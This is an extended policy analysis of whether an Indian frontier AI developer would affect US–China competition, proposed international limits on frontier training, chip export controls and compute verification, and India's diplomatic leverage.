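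China has a competing claim. In July 2026 it formed partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at its AI conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times (2026). They belong to the new World AI Cooperation Organisation, based in the city. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article, counts 29 participants and says many BRICS members joined but India didn't. It argues that staying out could leave India isolated when others write the rules. India had good reason for caution, since Beijing would probably dominate an organisation it founded and hosts.

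Chinese open models give Beijing something practical to offer, because a government in Africa can adapt one without waiting for a summit. An Indian model in the follower case could compete with them if it was cheap and worked well in many languages, even if it wasn't at the frontier. It might improve India's standing among developing countries more than a closed frontier model would, but it wouldn't give Indian diplomats much influence over the US–China talks.

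India's ties with Washington make its claim harder to sustain. India has signed the San Francisco Declaration, an American-led agreement to protect the supply chains behind AI, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* (2026). It was invited to join without having a frontier model, probably because of its market, engineers and position between the United States and China. India can belong to this group and still help poorer countries, but governments outside it may doubt that India will defend their access to AI if this upsets its American partners.

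### How a frontier model could change India's aims

India's interests would change if it had a leading AI developer. Indian officials can now criticise the concentration of AI in a few countries without giving anything up. With a leading developer in India, stricter rules on access, testing or training would also apply to an Indian company, and the government would have to decide whether to accept the drawbacks.

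India's nuclear policy shows how much its negotiating position can change. India proposed an end to nuclear testing in 1954 and later rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. After its 1998 tests, it kept demanding disarmament but also sought recognition as a responsible nuclear power and admission to the groups that control exports. It kept some of its earlier principles but gained an interest in preventing the technology from spreading further.

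Having a frontier model could make India more cautious about AI. The government might support strong protection of model weights if an Indian company had valuable weights to lose, and it might care more about loss of control if dangerous models were running in Indian data centres. But it might instead protect the company from foreign inspectors and demand exemptions so that it could catch up. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) would face that choice directly, because it both funds Indian developers and leads AI policy.

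## What an Indian developer would mean for an agreement to limit frontier AI

Suppose the United States and China agree to stop training AI models above a certain level of capability, and each can check that the other has stopped. An Indian developer two years behind them is outside the agreement and keeps training. At first its models are well below the limit, so neither government has much reason to worry. Two years later they may have reached the limit, and if the developer continues past it, it will have the most capable models in the world.

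No such agreement is close. The US–China talks have produced no limits on training, and Business Standard reported in September 2026 that the Trump administration opposed a halt because it could give China an advantage. But the example shows the difference between relative and absolute capability. Relative capability is how a developer compares with its rivals at a given date, and it determines who leads. Most of the danger depends on absolute capability, which is what a model can do regardless of how good the others are. If a developer always stays two years behind the leaders, its models in 2028 can still do what the best models could do in 2026.

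A model's danger also depends partly on defences. If the leading developers keep improving their models, defenders in 2028 will have better tools against an attacker who uses a 2026-level model. Under a halt, defenders would have more time to repair their systems but no better models to help them. For some threats, defence may never catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives biological weapons as a possible example.

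### How long a follower would take

Developers need less training compute each year to reach a given capability. Suppose the limit requires G times as much compute as the Indian developer has. The requirement falls by a factor f each year, while the developer's own compute grows by a factor g. After t years the developer reaches the limit if

(f × g)ᵗ = G, so t = ln G / ln(f × g)

If an Indian developer has a hundredth of the necessary compute, and the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, the developer will have enough in 4.2 years if its own compute stays the same. If its compute doubles every year, it will have enough in 2.6 years.

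The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study that Anson Ho of Epoch AI co-wrote, and he now thinks progress is faster. His best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), is that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Chips' performance per dollar also rises by 49 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so a developer that spends the same amount each year gets more compute.

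| Yearly fall in compute needed | Same compute each year | Same spending each year | Compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 3.1 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 times (best guess) | 2.0 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 50 times | 1.2 years | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |

Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is about 6, based on the scores of 179 models on 38 tests, combined into a single scale. The highest estimate, about 60, is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.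 All these estimates use incomplete data because leading developers often keep their training compute secret.

India's actual gap is probably larger than a hundredfold. On the assumptions used earlier, Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model would take about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If the leaders' training compute has kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4, the best models of December 2026 took about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 700 times as much. At Ho's best guess, Sarvam would match those models in 2.8 years if its training compute stayed constant, or in 2.2 years if it doubled every year. His full range gives 1.7 to 9.5 years with constant compute.

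A follower might catch up faster than this through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a better one. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models were on average only four months behind the best closed ones. Distillation would be less useful for exceeding the limit, because there would be no better model to learn from.

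Progress could also be slower, because a developer with little compute may gain less from new methods than the average rate suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer. In the study's experiments, this cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 for very small runs and by a factor of 26 for runs thirty times larger. The other was a better balance between model size and training data. The experiments were tiny by modern standards, so it is uncertain how far the pattern extends.

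An agreement could slow progress further by stopping research at the companies that produced many of the new methods. An Indian developer would then probably catch up quickly at first, using methods others had already found, and more slowly once it had to find its own. Sarvam can still make some easy gains, since gpt-oss-120B outscored Sarvam-105B with half as many active parameters.

### India's position on slowing down

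India's government does not intend to slow its AI research. IT ministry sources were asked on September 21, 2026 whether India was considering a slowdown, after researchers at leading companies had given stark public warnings. They replied that India had no reason to pause because it was not at the frontier. "The issue is coming up with frontier models," they said, according to Business Standard. They added that India had never necessarily intended to build such models and wanted applications that would work for its people. CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) quotes analysts who likewise thought that wider adoption and its consequences were a more immediate concern for India.

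For India's present models this is reasonable. Pausing Chariot-1 would deprive people of a better speech model for Indian languages and would hardly reduce catastrophic risk. Halting all AI research would also be a poor way to deal with dangers that come mainly from a few very capable models.

Indian success would weaken the argument, but how soon depends on what "frontier" means. If it means the best models at any given date, a developer in the follower case could use the argument indefinitely. But the September warnings were about what AI models could do or might soon be able to do. If those models are dangerous enough to justify a pause, so is an Indian model that matches them. If "frontier" means that level of capability, the argument would stop holding between September 2027 and September 2028 for a developer one to two years behind. In the leading case, it would already be false under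 either definition.

Indian officials would then need a different reason to continue, and they could take one from climate negotiations. India has long argued that countries which industrialised late should have more time to cut emissions, and its net zero target is 2070, twenty years later than that of many rich countries. It could similarly ask to catch up in AI before it stops. This would be compatible with a fixed limit on capability, since India could train models up to the limit, but much harder to reconcile with a freeze on all large training runs.

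### What published proposals would require of India

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose such a freeze. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Members could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, or their equivalent, at a single site only if inspectors monitored it. People could keep using existing models.

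These limits would affect India on its present path as well:

| New training run of this size | Estimated compute | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-30B | 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Sarvam-105B | 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Sarvam's trillion-parameter model | About 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

Even an ordinary model with 11 billion parameters, the size of Chariot's, would cross the lower threshold after training on about 150 billion tokens, roughly an eightieth of Sarvam-105B's training data. The cluster Sarvam used was 256 times the size limit for unmonitored clusters in member countries. Inspectors would also check that approved runs used no new methods, because Scher and colleagues want to ban research that makes general models more capable. They intend the ban to be narrow, but it might cover some of Chariot's work on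 training efficiency.

The Indian government would object that American and Chinese companies could keep selling access to models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while an Indian company could no longer build an equivalent. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it divided countries in much the same way. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposal would offer poorer members technical help, cost-sharing and access to the coalition's computers for safe uses. That might satisfy a country that only wants applications, but not one that wants its own frontier developer.

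Conjecture, a London AI company, has proposed that middle-sized countries form a coalition without waiting for the United States or China to join. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with non-members, and impose heavier penalties on any state that crossed agreed limits on AI research. The penalties would escalate to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases members could claim a right to use force in self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of both world output and world population.

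India's population would make it very important to this plan, regardless of its models. It has nearly 18 per cent of the world's people, though only about 4 per cent of world output at market exchange rates. India and the European Union together would just about satisfy both conditions. Without India, the EU would need partners with a combined population of about 1.2 billion.

But joining would be difficult for India. It would have to restrict AI services from the United States until the United States joined, after spending the summer of 2026 asking the American government not to cut them off. Sarvam's hosting service would also have to drop its Chinese models if the restrictions covered them. The American government could threaten Indian exports in return, and although Conjecture suggests that members would share such losses, nobody has tested whether they would. An Indian government that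 believed superintelligence threatened the country's survival might accept these consequences, but the present government has shown no sign of believing this.

Two other proposals would leave India more freedom. An essay described in Axios' *First look* (2026) recommends a deal between all major powers and a verified slowdown by the United States and China over perhaps a decade. Companies in several countries would continue developing AI slowly, and one of them might be Indian. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes an international organisation that would control computing power and give every participating nation the means to monitor and halt dangerous projects. If India took part, it could halt dangerous projects in other countries, but other participants could also halt an Indian developer's projects.

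### Whether chip controls would bind India anyway

An agreement might not need India's consent. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement can work without every country because AI chips come from so few suppliers. American companies design most of them, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of them with machines that only ASML of the Netherlands can build. Three South Korean and American companies dominate the market for the memory these chips need. A coalition that controlled these suppliers could stop selling chips to India. It would also monitor its own data centres, so an Indian developer couldn't rent computing power abroad. India's existing chips would gradually fail or become obsolete.

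This argument is strong for the leading case, Sarvam, which trained its models on imported Nvidia processors. No Indian factory makes comparable ones. If the coalition acted before an Indian developer came close to the limit, a large training run in India would become very difficult.

Algorithmic progress weakens the argument, because the chips already in India become more useful every year. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would, at the threefold rate, have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor ever smaller clusters. MIRI's Technical Governance Team accepts that progress outside the coalition could cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, but thinks this would take a country with little compute many years. The figures above suggest it could take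 two or three years if progress continues at its recent rate. The longer estimate is more plausible if India is cut off from foreign research as well as foreign chips.

Chip controls also do little about a model that already exists. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) notes that the weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte. Thirteen H100s can hold that much, fewer than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. Sarvam has published the weights of its main models. If an Indian developer did the same with a dangerous model, the coalition could no longer control who used it.

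The political difficulty may be greater than the technical one. Washington would have to deny chips to India, which it treats as a partner in AI supply chains. The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as precedents for dealing with countries that stay outside an agreement. North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, has faced heavy sanctions, while Iran, which doesn't, has also suffered repeated sabotage. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement allows limited cyber and military operations as a last resort, but few governments would risk attacking a data centre in nuclear-armed India. Sanctions would realistically be the limit, and the United States lifted most of its sanctions on India within a few years of imposing them over the 1998 nuclear tests.

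India would probably not be the first country to undo a US–China halt on frontier AI development. Scher and colleagues expect that, without global enforcement, the next closest developer would do so, probably in a couple of years. In late 2026, that developer would more likely be French or Emirati than Indian. A coalition that could restrain Mistral and MBZUAI could probably restrain Sarvam too, at least while Sarvam remained behind them.

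### Whether success would give India a reason to join

An Indian developer could also make an agreement easier. If the leading developers stopped while India was six months behind, India would keep a model nearly as good as theirs. The freeze would then look much less like the Non-Proliferation Treaty to India than if it had no comparable model. The freeze would also bind China, which matters to India because the two countries have a disputed border. And India could offer to stop its own developer in return for better terms.

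The proposal by Scher and colleagues could allow such a bargain. It gives control to an executive council that starts with the United States and China, and they expect the council might add states with "specific leverage over AI development". They also want to keep the council small, so India would have no guarantee of a seat. The idea that an Indian developer would make India more willing to join is an inference from India's interests and does not seem to appear in any published proposal.

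The inference is weakest in the follower case. A developer well below the limit has little to offer, and it would benefit if its competitors stopped while it continued. Once it passed them, foreign customers who wanted a better model would have to come to India. For this reason, the MIRI team expects companies outside an agreement to lobby their governments against joining. The Indian government would probably be sympathetic to Sarvam, because it promotes the company as a source of national independence. The follower case is therefore the most difficult one for an agreement, even though it would hardly affect the race.

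More frontier developers would complicate the negotiations even if each government were willing in principle. Barnett argues that a US–China agreement is plausible partly because those two countries dominate both AI and world politics and could bring in their allies. If development spreads to more countries, negotiators will have to satisfy more governments, some of which may follow neither power. India could well be one of them, since it works with China in BRICS and with the United States on supply chains.

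But India doesn't need a frontier model to have a reason to join. At the June talks in Washington, Krishnan of the IT ministry said that India could build models such as Anthropic's Claude into its digital infrastructure only if nobody could abruptly cut them off (*India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026). A treaty that guaranteed access to existing models would meet that need better than a verbal assurance. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises middle powers to secure such access and build up industries that complement AI. It does not recommend developing frontier models, because catching up with the United States seems very hard.

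A country that trains large models would be better at verifying compliance. Inspectors have to distinguish training from ordinary use, recognise unapproved methods and interview researchers about their work, and people who have run large training projects are best qualified to do this. India could already supply some of these people, and could supply more in the follower case. But other governments would first want to inspect India's own data centres, including any that its armed forces use.

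India's nuclear agreement shows how an AI agreement could go wrong. India placed 14 of its 22 reactors under international inspection and kept the other eight, along with its military facilities, outside. Other governments accepted this because they already knew that India had nuclear weapons and were not trying to stop it from making more. An AI agreement would have the stricter aim of preventing anyone from training a model above the limit. One uninspected military data centre with several thousand modern chips could be enough to train such a model, so exempting military sites would leave the main risk in place. The United States and China would also be asked to open their military sites, and India would be unlikely to open its own unless they did.

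## The argument that Indian frontier models would matter little

An Indian developer might train an excellent model without changing much outside India. The best case for expecting this has three premises:

1. An Indian model would run on foreign chips, so the suppliers and their governments would keep control.
2. Buyers can already choose strong open-weight models, most of them Chinese, so one more would add little.
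3. India's influence comes from its users, engineers, data centres and place in supply chains, all of which it has without a frontier model.

### Dependence on foreign chips

India buys its AI chips abroad. In *Build, Not Buy*, Bhandari (2026) credits the IndiaAI Mission with assembling about 38,000 GPUs by late 2025, nearly four times its first target. But he observes that most of the government's recent white papers on AI treat computing power as something to buy rather than manufacture.

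American export terms currently favour India. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. India isn't on the list. The rule is meant to stop chips from being diverted, mainly to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule also restores older licence requirements for certain country groups, but India has long been outside those groups. Indian buyers therefore seem to need no new licence.

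These terms could change quickly. The US commerce secretary can add a country to the list after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. The Commerce Department may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade their export status. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped India's imports of advanced chips. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later without enforcing it.

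Membership of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, doesn't guarantee access to chips either. India joined on February 20, 2026, during the New Delhi summit. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) lists Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel among the earlier members. On November 15, India, the United States and eight other countries signed the group's San Francisco Declaration (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). It covers chips, software, energy, ports and logistics, according to *India's new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (Makhana Mornings, 2026), an article on a small business site. The declaration promises working groups but gives no country automatic access to controlled technology.

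Singapore also signed the declaration, and the United States announced its new chip rule the same day (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). If Washington can impose licence checks on a partner on the day it signs, it could do the same to India.

The United States keeps some control over chips after they are sold. A data centre in India may now need American authorisation for new chips if it rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 760 H100s. Nvidia will also require specialist AI cloud providers outside the United States to use a tool that verifies where its chips are. Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on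 overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that American officials will be able to audit the results.

How much this matters depends on the size of the model an Indian developer wants to train. Dhruvaraj reports that Sarvam has access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and wants 10,000. The table shows how long various stocks of chips would need for the main stage of training, using earlier estimates of about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Sarvam's planned trillion-parameter model and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a leading model of December 2026:

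| Chips | Sarvam's planned model | A leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam's 2,000 Blackwells | 45 days | 88 years |
| Sarvam's target of 10,000 Blackwells | 9 days | 18 years |
| The mission's 38,000 GPUs | 5 days | 10 years |
| 100,000 GPUs, the government's target for the end of 2026 | 2 days | 4 years |

The figures assume that every chip runs at 40 per cent of its rated speed. The last two rows also assume that all the GPUs are as fast as H100s and work as one cluster, which is generous because the mission's chips vary in type and belong to different companies. Better training methods would shorten all these times, but the difference between the columns is very large. If the United States stopped selling chips to India tomorrow, an Indian developer could still train a follower's model but would have almost no chance of matching the leaders.

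Suppliers have less control once a developer has trained its model, because they can't take back the weights. Suppose 100 million people each use 5,000 tokens per day, and each H100 runs at a tenth of its rated speed. At two operations per active parameter for each token, Sarvam-105B would need about 1,200 H100s, and the planned model would need about 12,000 if it keeps the same proportion of active parameters. Both would need more during busy hours. Still, India already has enough chips to run either model for a large part of the population until the chips wear out, which usually takes several years.

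Owning the weights doesn't guarantee that a model stays independent, however. Singh and Sengupta (2025) point out in *Sovereign AI* that it can become dependent later through updates, training on user feedback and connections to foreign services. They think India lacks a coordinated way to govern these changes. A developer that stops updating its model avoids the problem, but falls behind within months.

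The weakest step in the chip argument is the inference that an Indian model would matter little because chip suppliers keep control. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips, and OpenAI still promised to release some models earlier because of DeepSeek's R1. An Indian developer could provoke a similar reaction before US officials decided to cut off its chip supply.

### Whether buyers need another open model

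Sarvam's business is good evidence that buyers already have plenty of choice. Most of the models on its hosting service, Token Factory, are Chinese. *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* (Bordoloi, 2026) lists models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba, and only one from Sarvam. Sarvam knows Indian customers well and has every reason to promote its own work, yet it evidently expects them to want Chinese models. The catalogue doesn't show how much customers use each model.

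Many Indians were dismayed because they had expected Sarvam to compete with American and Chinese models. Bordoloi defends the company, arguing that hosting income can keep it in business while it works on better models. He also takes seriously the complaint that public money is subsidising processors that mainly run Chinese models. But Sarvam's subsidised access had ended in March, which seems to weaken that complaint.

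Indian officials have accepted Chinese models too, at least when hosted in India. In January 2025 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, said India would host DeepSeek's models on its own servers to address privacy concerns.

Vivek Raghavan, who has a commercial interest in the question as Sarvam's co-founder, argues that dependence on foreign models could make India a "digital colony". "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said in Bengaluru in November, according to Business Standard, and he compared this with colonial India's exports of cotton and imports of cloth. His argument is strongest for services such as ChatGPT, which send users' questions to a foreign company. It is much weaker for a Chinese open-weight model running on an Indian server, because the data can stay in India and nobody abroad can switch the model off.

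There are better reasons to doubt that Chinese models are a full substitute for Indian ones. A buyer can download a model's weights but usually can't inspect its training data, so it may miss hidden behaviour or political censorship. Chinese developers might also stop publishing their newest models, by choice or because their government makes them. Indian buyers would keep the old versions, but these would soon be out of date. If Sarvam trained a model of similar quality, an Indian ministry could ask how it was trained and rely on the company for the next version.

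Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, made a related argument at the New Delhi summit. Nolan reports that he wanted every organisation that depends on AI to have access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the same audience that countries should build their own capabilities on top of American technology, because complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic. Both men were promoting their own side's products, but the American directive of June 2026 that cut off Anthropic's models supports Mensch's worry about losing access more than Kratsios's reassurance.

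A domestic model could also help India bargain for access to better foreign models, but it would help less if an open model nearly as good as the Indian one were already available. Suppose the best American model is worth 100 to India and the best alternative is worth 40. India should then be willing to concede anything worth less than 60 to keep its access. An Indian model worth 70 would lower that limit to 30. If India could already use a Chinese open model worth 65, the Indian model would lower the limit only from 35 to 30.

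The result depends on which tasks officials would trust a Chinese model with. They might accept one for translating farm advice but reject it for military planning or running the electricity grid. India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps in 2020 after a deadly border clash, so another crisis could end ordinary use of Chinese models too. A moderately good Indian model would then be far more valuable than its test scores suggest. Governments that distrust both Washington and Beijing might also want it, though they could choose one from Mistral instead.

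Chinese competition would matter even in the leading case. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. If that gap holds, an Indian developer six months behind would offer nothing better. It would give buyers a clearly better choice only if it overtook the Chinese open models, kept pace with the frontier while they fell behind, or had another advantage, such as language. It could still affect other developers considerably, since a company may react to a new competitor even when customers have several alternatives.

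### Leverage from users

Hundreds of millions of people in India use foreign chatbots. Dhruvaraj cites the data firm Sensor Tower, which counted 330 million monthly users of ChatGPT in India in May 2026, 229 million of Gemini and 72.3 million of Claude, up from 13.3 million for Claude in December 2025. Many people use more than one, so the figures can't be added. Anthropic said in February that India had become its second-largest market.

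These users have brought in little money so far. Indians spent about ₹112.8 crore (roughly $12.5 million) on the ChatGPT app between April and June 2026, or ₹3.4 per monthly user over the three months. They spent ₹62.2 crore on Claude, about ₹8.6 per user. These figures leave out business customers, and OpenAI's offer of a free year must have reduced ChatGPT's total. Companies may also value Indian users for their feedback, their data or what they might spend later. But losing 330 million Indian users would reduce OpenAI's revenue today by less than the size of that group might lead one to expect.

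The threat would also have to be believable. India banned TikTok in 2020, when the app had about 200 million Indian users, but TikTok was Chinese and mostly for entertainment. The government has given no sign that it would restrict ChatGPT or Claude, and in June 2026 it was asking Washington to keep access open. A ban would hurt Indian programmers, students and outsourcing companies long before it hurt OpenAI.

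A less drastic policy could work better. India could let foreign companies sell frontier models only if they tested them for dangerous capabilities and for jailbreaks in Indian languages, much as the European Union sets conditions for its own market. This would affect the safety of the best models even if no Indian developer were near the frontier. The companies might comply because testing would cost them less than losing the Indian market. American officials could object, however, as Kratsios rejected centralised oversight of AI in his New Delhi speech.

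A domestic model would make such conditions easier to enforce. If a foreign company refused to comply, officials could restrict it and offer people an alternative. The earlier estimate suggests that existing chips could run a basic service for 100 million people. But Sarvam reported only about two million conversations a day in the summer, and software engineers would immediately notice the difference in quality. The government could also offer a Chinese open model instead of an Indian one, if it trusted one. So the premise is right that the user base gives India influence without a frontier model, but a competent domestic model would make that influence easier to use.

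### Engineers and data centres

Indian engineers are important to American AI and chip companies, but the Indian government has little control over these engineers. It can't recall those in California, and those in Bengaluru mostly work for private employers who would resist being used in a diplomatic dispute. Talent helps explain why Washington wants India as a partner, but the Indian government would find it very hard to withhold that talent to influence safety rules.

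Data centres are easier to control because they can't be moved. Singh and colleagues report that India generates nearly 20 per cent of the world's data but has only about 3 per cent of its data-centre capacity. They expect India's capacity to grow from about 1.5 gigawatts in 2025 to 9 gigawatts by 2030. At the New Delhi summit, Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years for AI and data infrastructure, and the Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035. The American curbs on South-East Asia could bring in more investment, and Patrika (2026), a Hindi news site, describes them as a chance for India to become a global hub.

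Large data centres could give India a say in international safety rules regardless of who owns the models inside them. Any agreement that relied on inspecting computing sites would need India's cooperation if several gigawatts of capacity were on its territory. India could also require companies to report large training runs there. But for now it is offering cloud providers a long tax holiday to compete for investment, so officials will be reluctant to add conditions that might drive companies abroad.

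Physical limits could reduce India's influence. Most Indian data centres are in cities that are already short of water, and Singh and colleagues report that the data centres' water use could rise from 150 billion litres in 2025 to 358 billion in 2030. India's electricity network loses 16.64 per cent of the power generated, more than twice the usual world rate. The investments are also only pledged so far, and some of the pledges extend to 2035.

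A formula from Singh and Sengupta shows why India's data is of limited use without computing power. They measure a country's control over its AI models as

M = min(1, 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC)

where x is spending on models, a is how productive that spending is, D and C are the country's capacities in data and computing, each between 0 and 1, and θ is how strongly the two reinforce each other. Because D and C are multiplied, a shortage of one wastes the other. With D = 0.9 and θ = 0.5, raising C from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the last term from 0.045 to 0.225. These values are only an illustration. The formula also has an odd feature, since a country with no computing power at all could still gain nearly full control of its models by spending enough on them. And C should count only computing that India can direct. A data centre in Mumbai that runs OpenAI's models for OpenAI adds little to India's control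 over models, even if it adds to India's power as a regulator.

### Carnegie India's case for supply-chain leverage

Konark Bhandari of Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi, thinks India should look for influence in hardware. His essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues compares "strategic leverage" with "sovereignty moonshots", meaning very expensive attempts at self-sufficiency. He says India should find a bottleneck in the supply chain, a step that other countries can't easily do without, and build its economic and foreign policy around it. He considers joining Pax Silica a good start, but says India should act early because it may get worse terms as frontier AI grows.

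Bhandari's main candidate is the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that works alongside GPUs in a data centre. Demand for CPUs rose in late 2025 as companies used more of them to train and run AI models. Assembling, testing and packaging CPUs is easier than making the most advanced GPUs, and India is building factories for this work. He also sees an opportunity through Apple, which exports about $50 billion of goods from India and is a major customer of the chipmaker TSMC.

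India has made progress in chipmaking. Bhandari reported in July 2026 that Micron's assembly and test plant in Gujarat and Tata's packaging plant in Assam were close to commercial-scale production. Tata had also signed an agreement with ASML for India's first large commercial chip factory.

But a step that is easier for India to enter is also easier for others to take over. ASML has leverage because nobody else can build its best machines, whereas many companies in Asia can package a CPU. Malaysia handles roughly 13 per cent of the world's chip testing and packaging, yet in November the United States put it on the list of countries that need licences. India would need a much larger share, or a technique that others lacked, before it could credibly threaten to withhold anything. Bhandari himself notes that India's part in global supply chains has been limited.

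His argument is still a strong reason to doubt that a frontier model is the only or cheapest route to influence. India joined Pax Silica without one, and a packaging industry doesn't become obsolete when a competitor releases a better model. The two routes could also support each other. An Indian developer might get more reliable supplies of chips if American companies depended on Indian factories, and Nvidia already has a small financial interest in Sarvam's success, having invested $75 million in the company in 2026.

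### Which premises hold in each case

| Premise | Present path | Follower case | Leading case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers would keep control | Weak, since existing chips are enough | Partly true: a cut-off would hurt only gradually | True of further training, but not of published weights |
| Another model would add little | Mostly true outside Indian languages | Mostly true for buyers who trust Chinese models | Doubtful if the model beats Chinese open models |
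| India's influence comes from other assets | True | Mostly true, though a fallback model would help it bargain | Only partly true |

If India stays on its present path, the argument is right that Indian models will matter little to global competition, even though the premise about chips is weak. Sarvam's and Chariot's models give the leading developers no reason to hurry. India's influence over safety rules comes from its market and its diplomacy, and officials could make much more use of the market.

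The argument is also mostly right in the follower case, except about bargaining. A domestic model would be most useful to India if Washington restricted access again while India's relations with China were bad. It could then let Indian officials refuse unwelcome terms, including terms unrelated to safety. It would not give them a veto over an agreement between the United States and China.

The argument fails in the leading case, even though American control over chips would be greatest there. A developer that needed hundreds of thousands of new processors could not continue for long without the US government's consent. But American officials would have to decide whether to supply the chips, restrict them or demand safety conditions in return, and other developers would be making their own plans in the meantime. If the US government cut off the chips because of what the developer could do,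 the Indian model would already have changed American policy.
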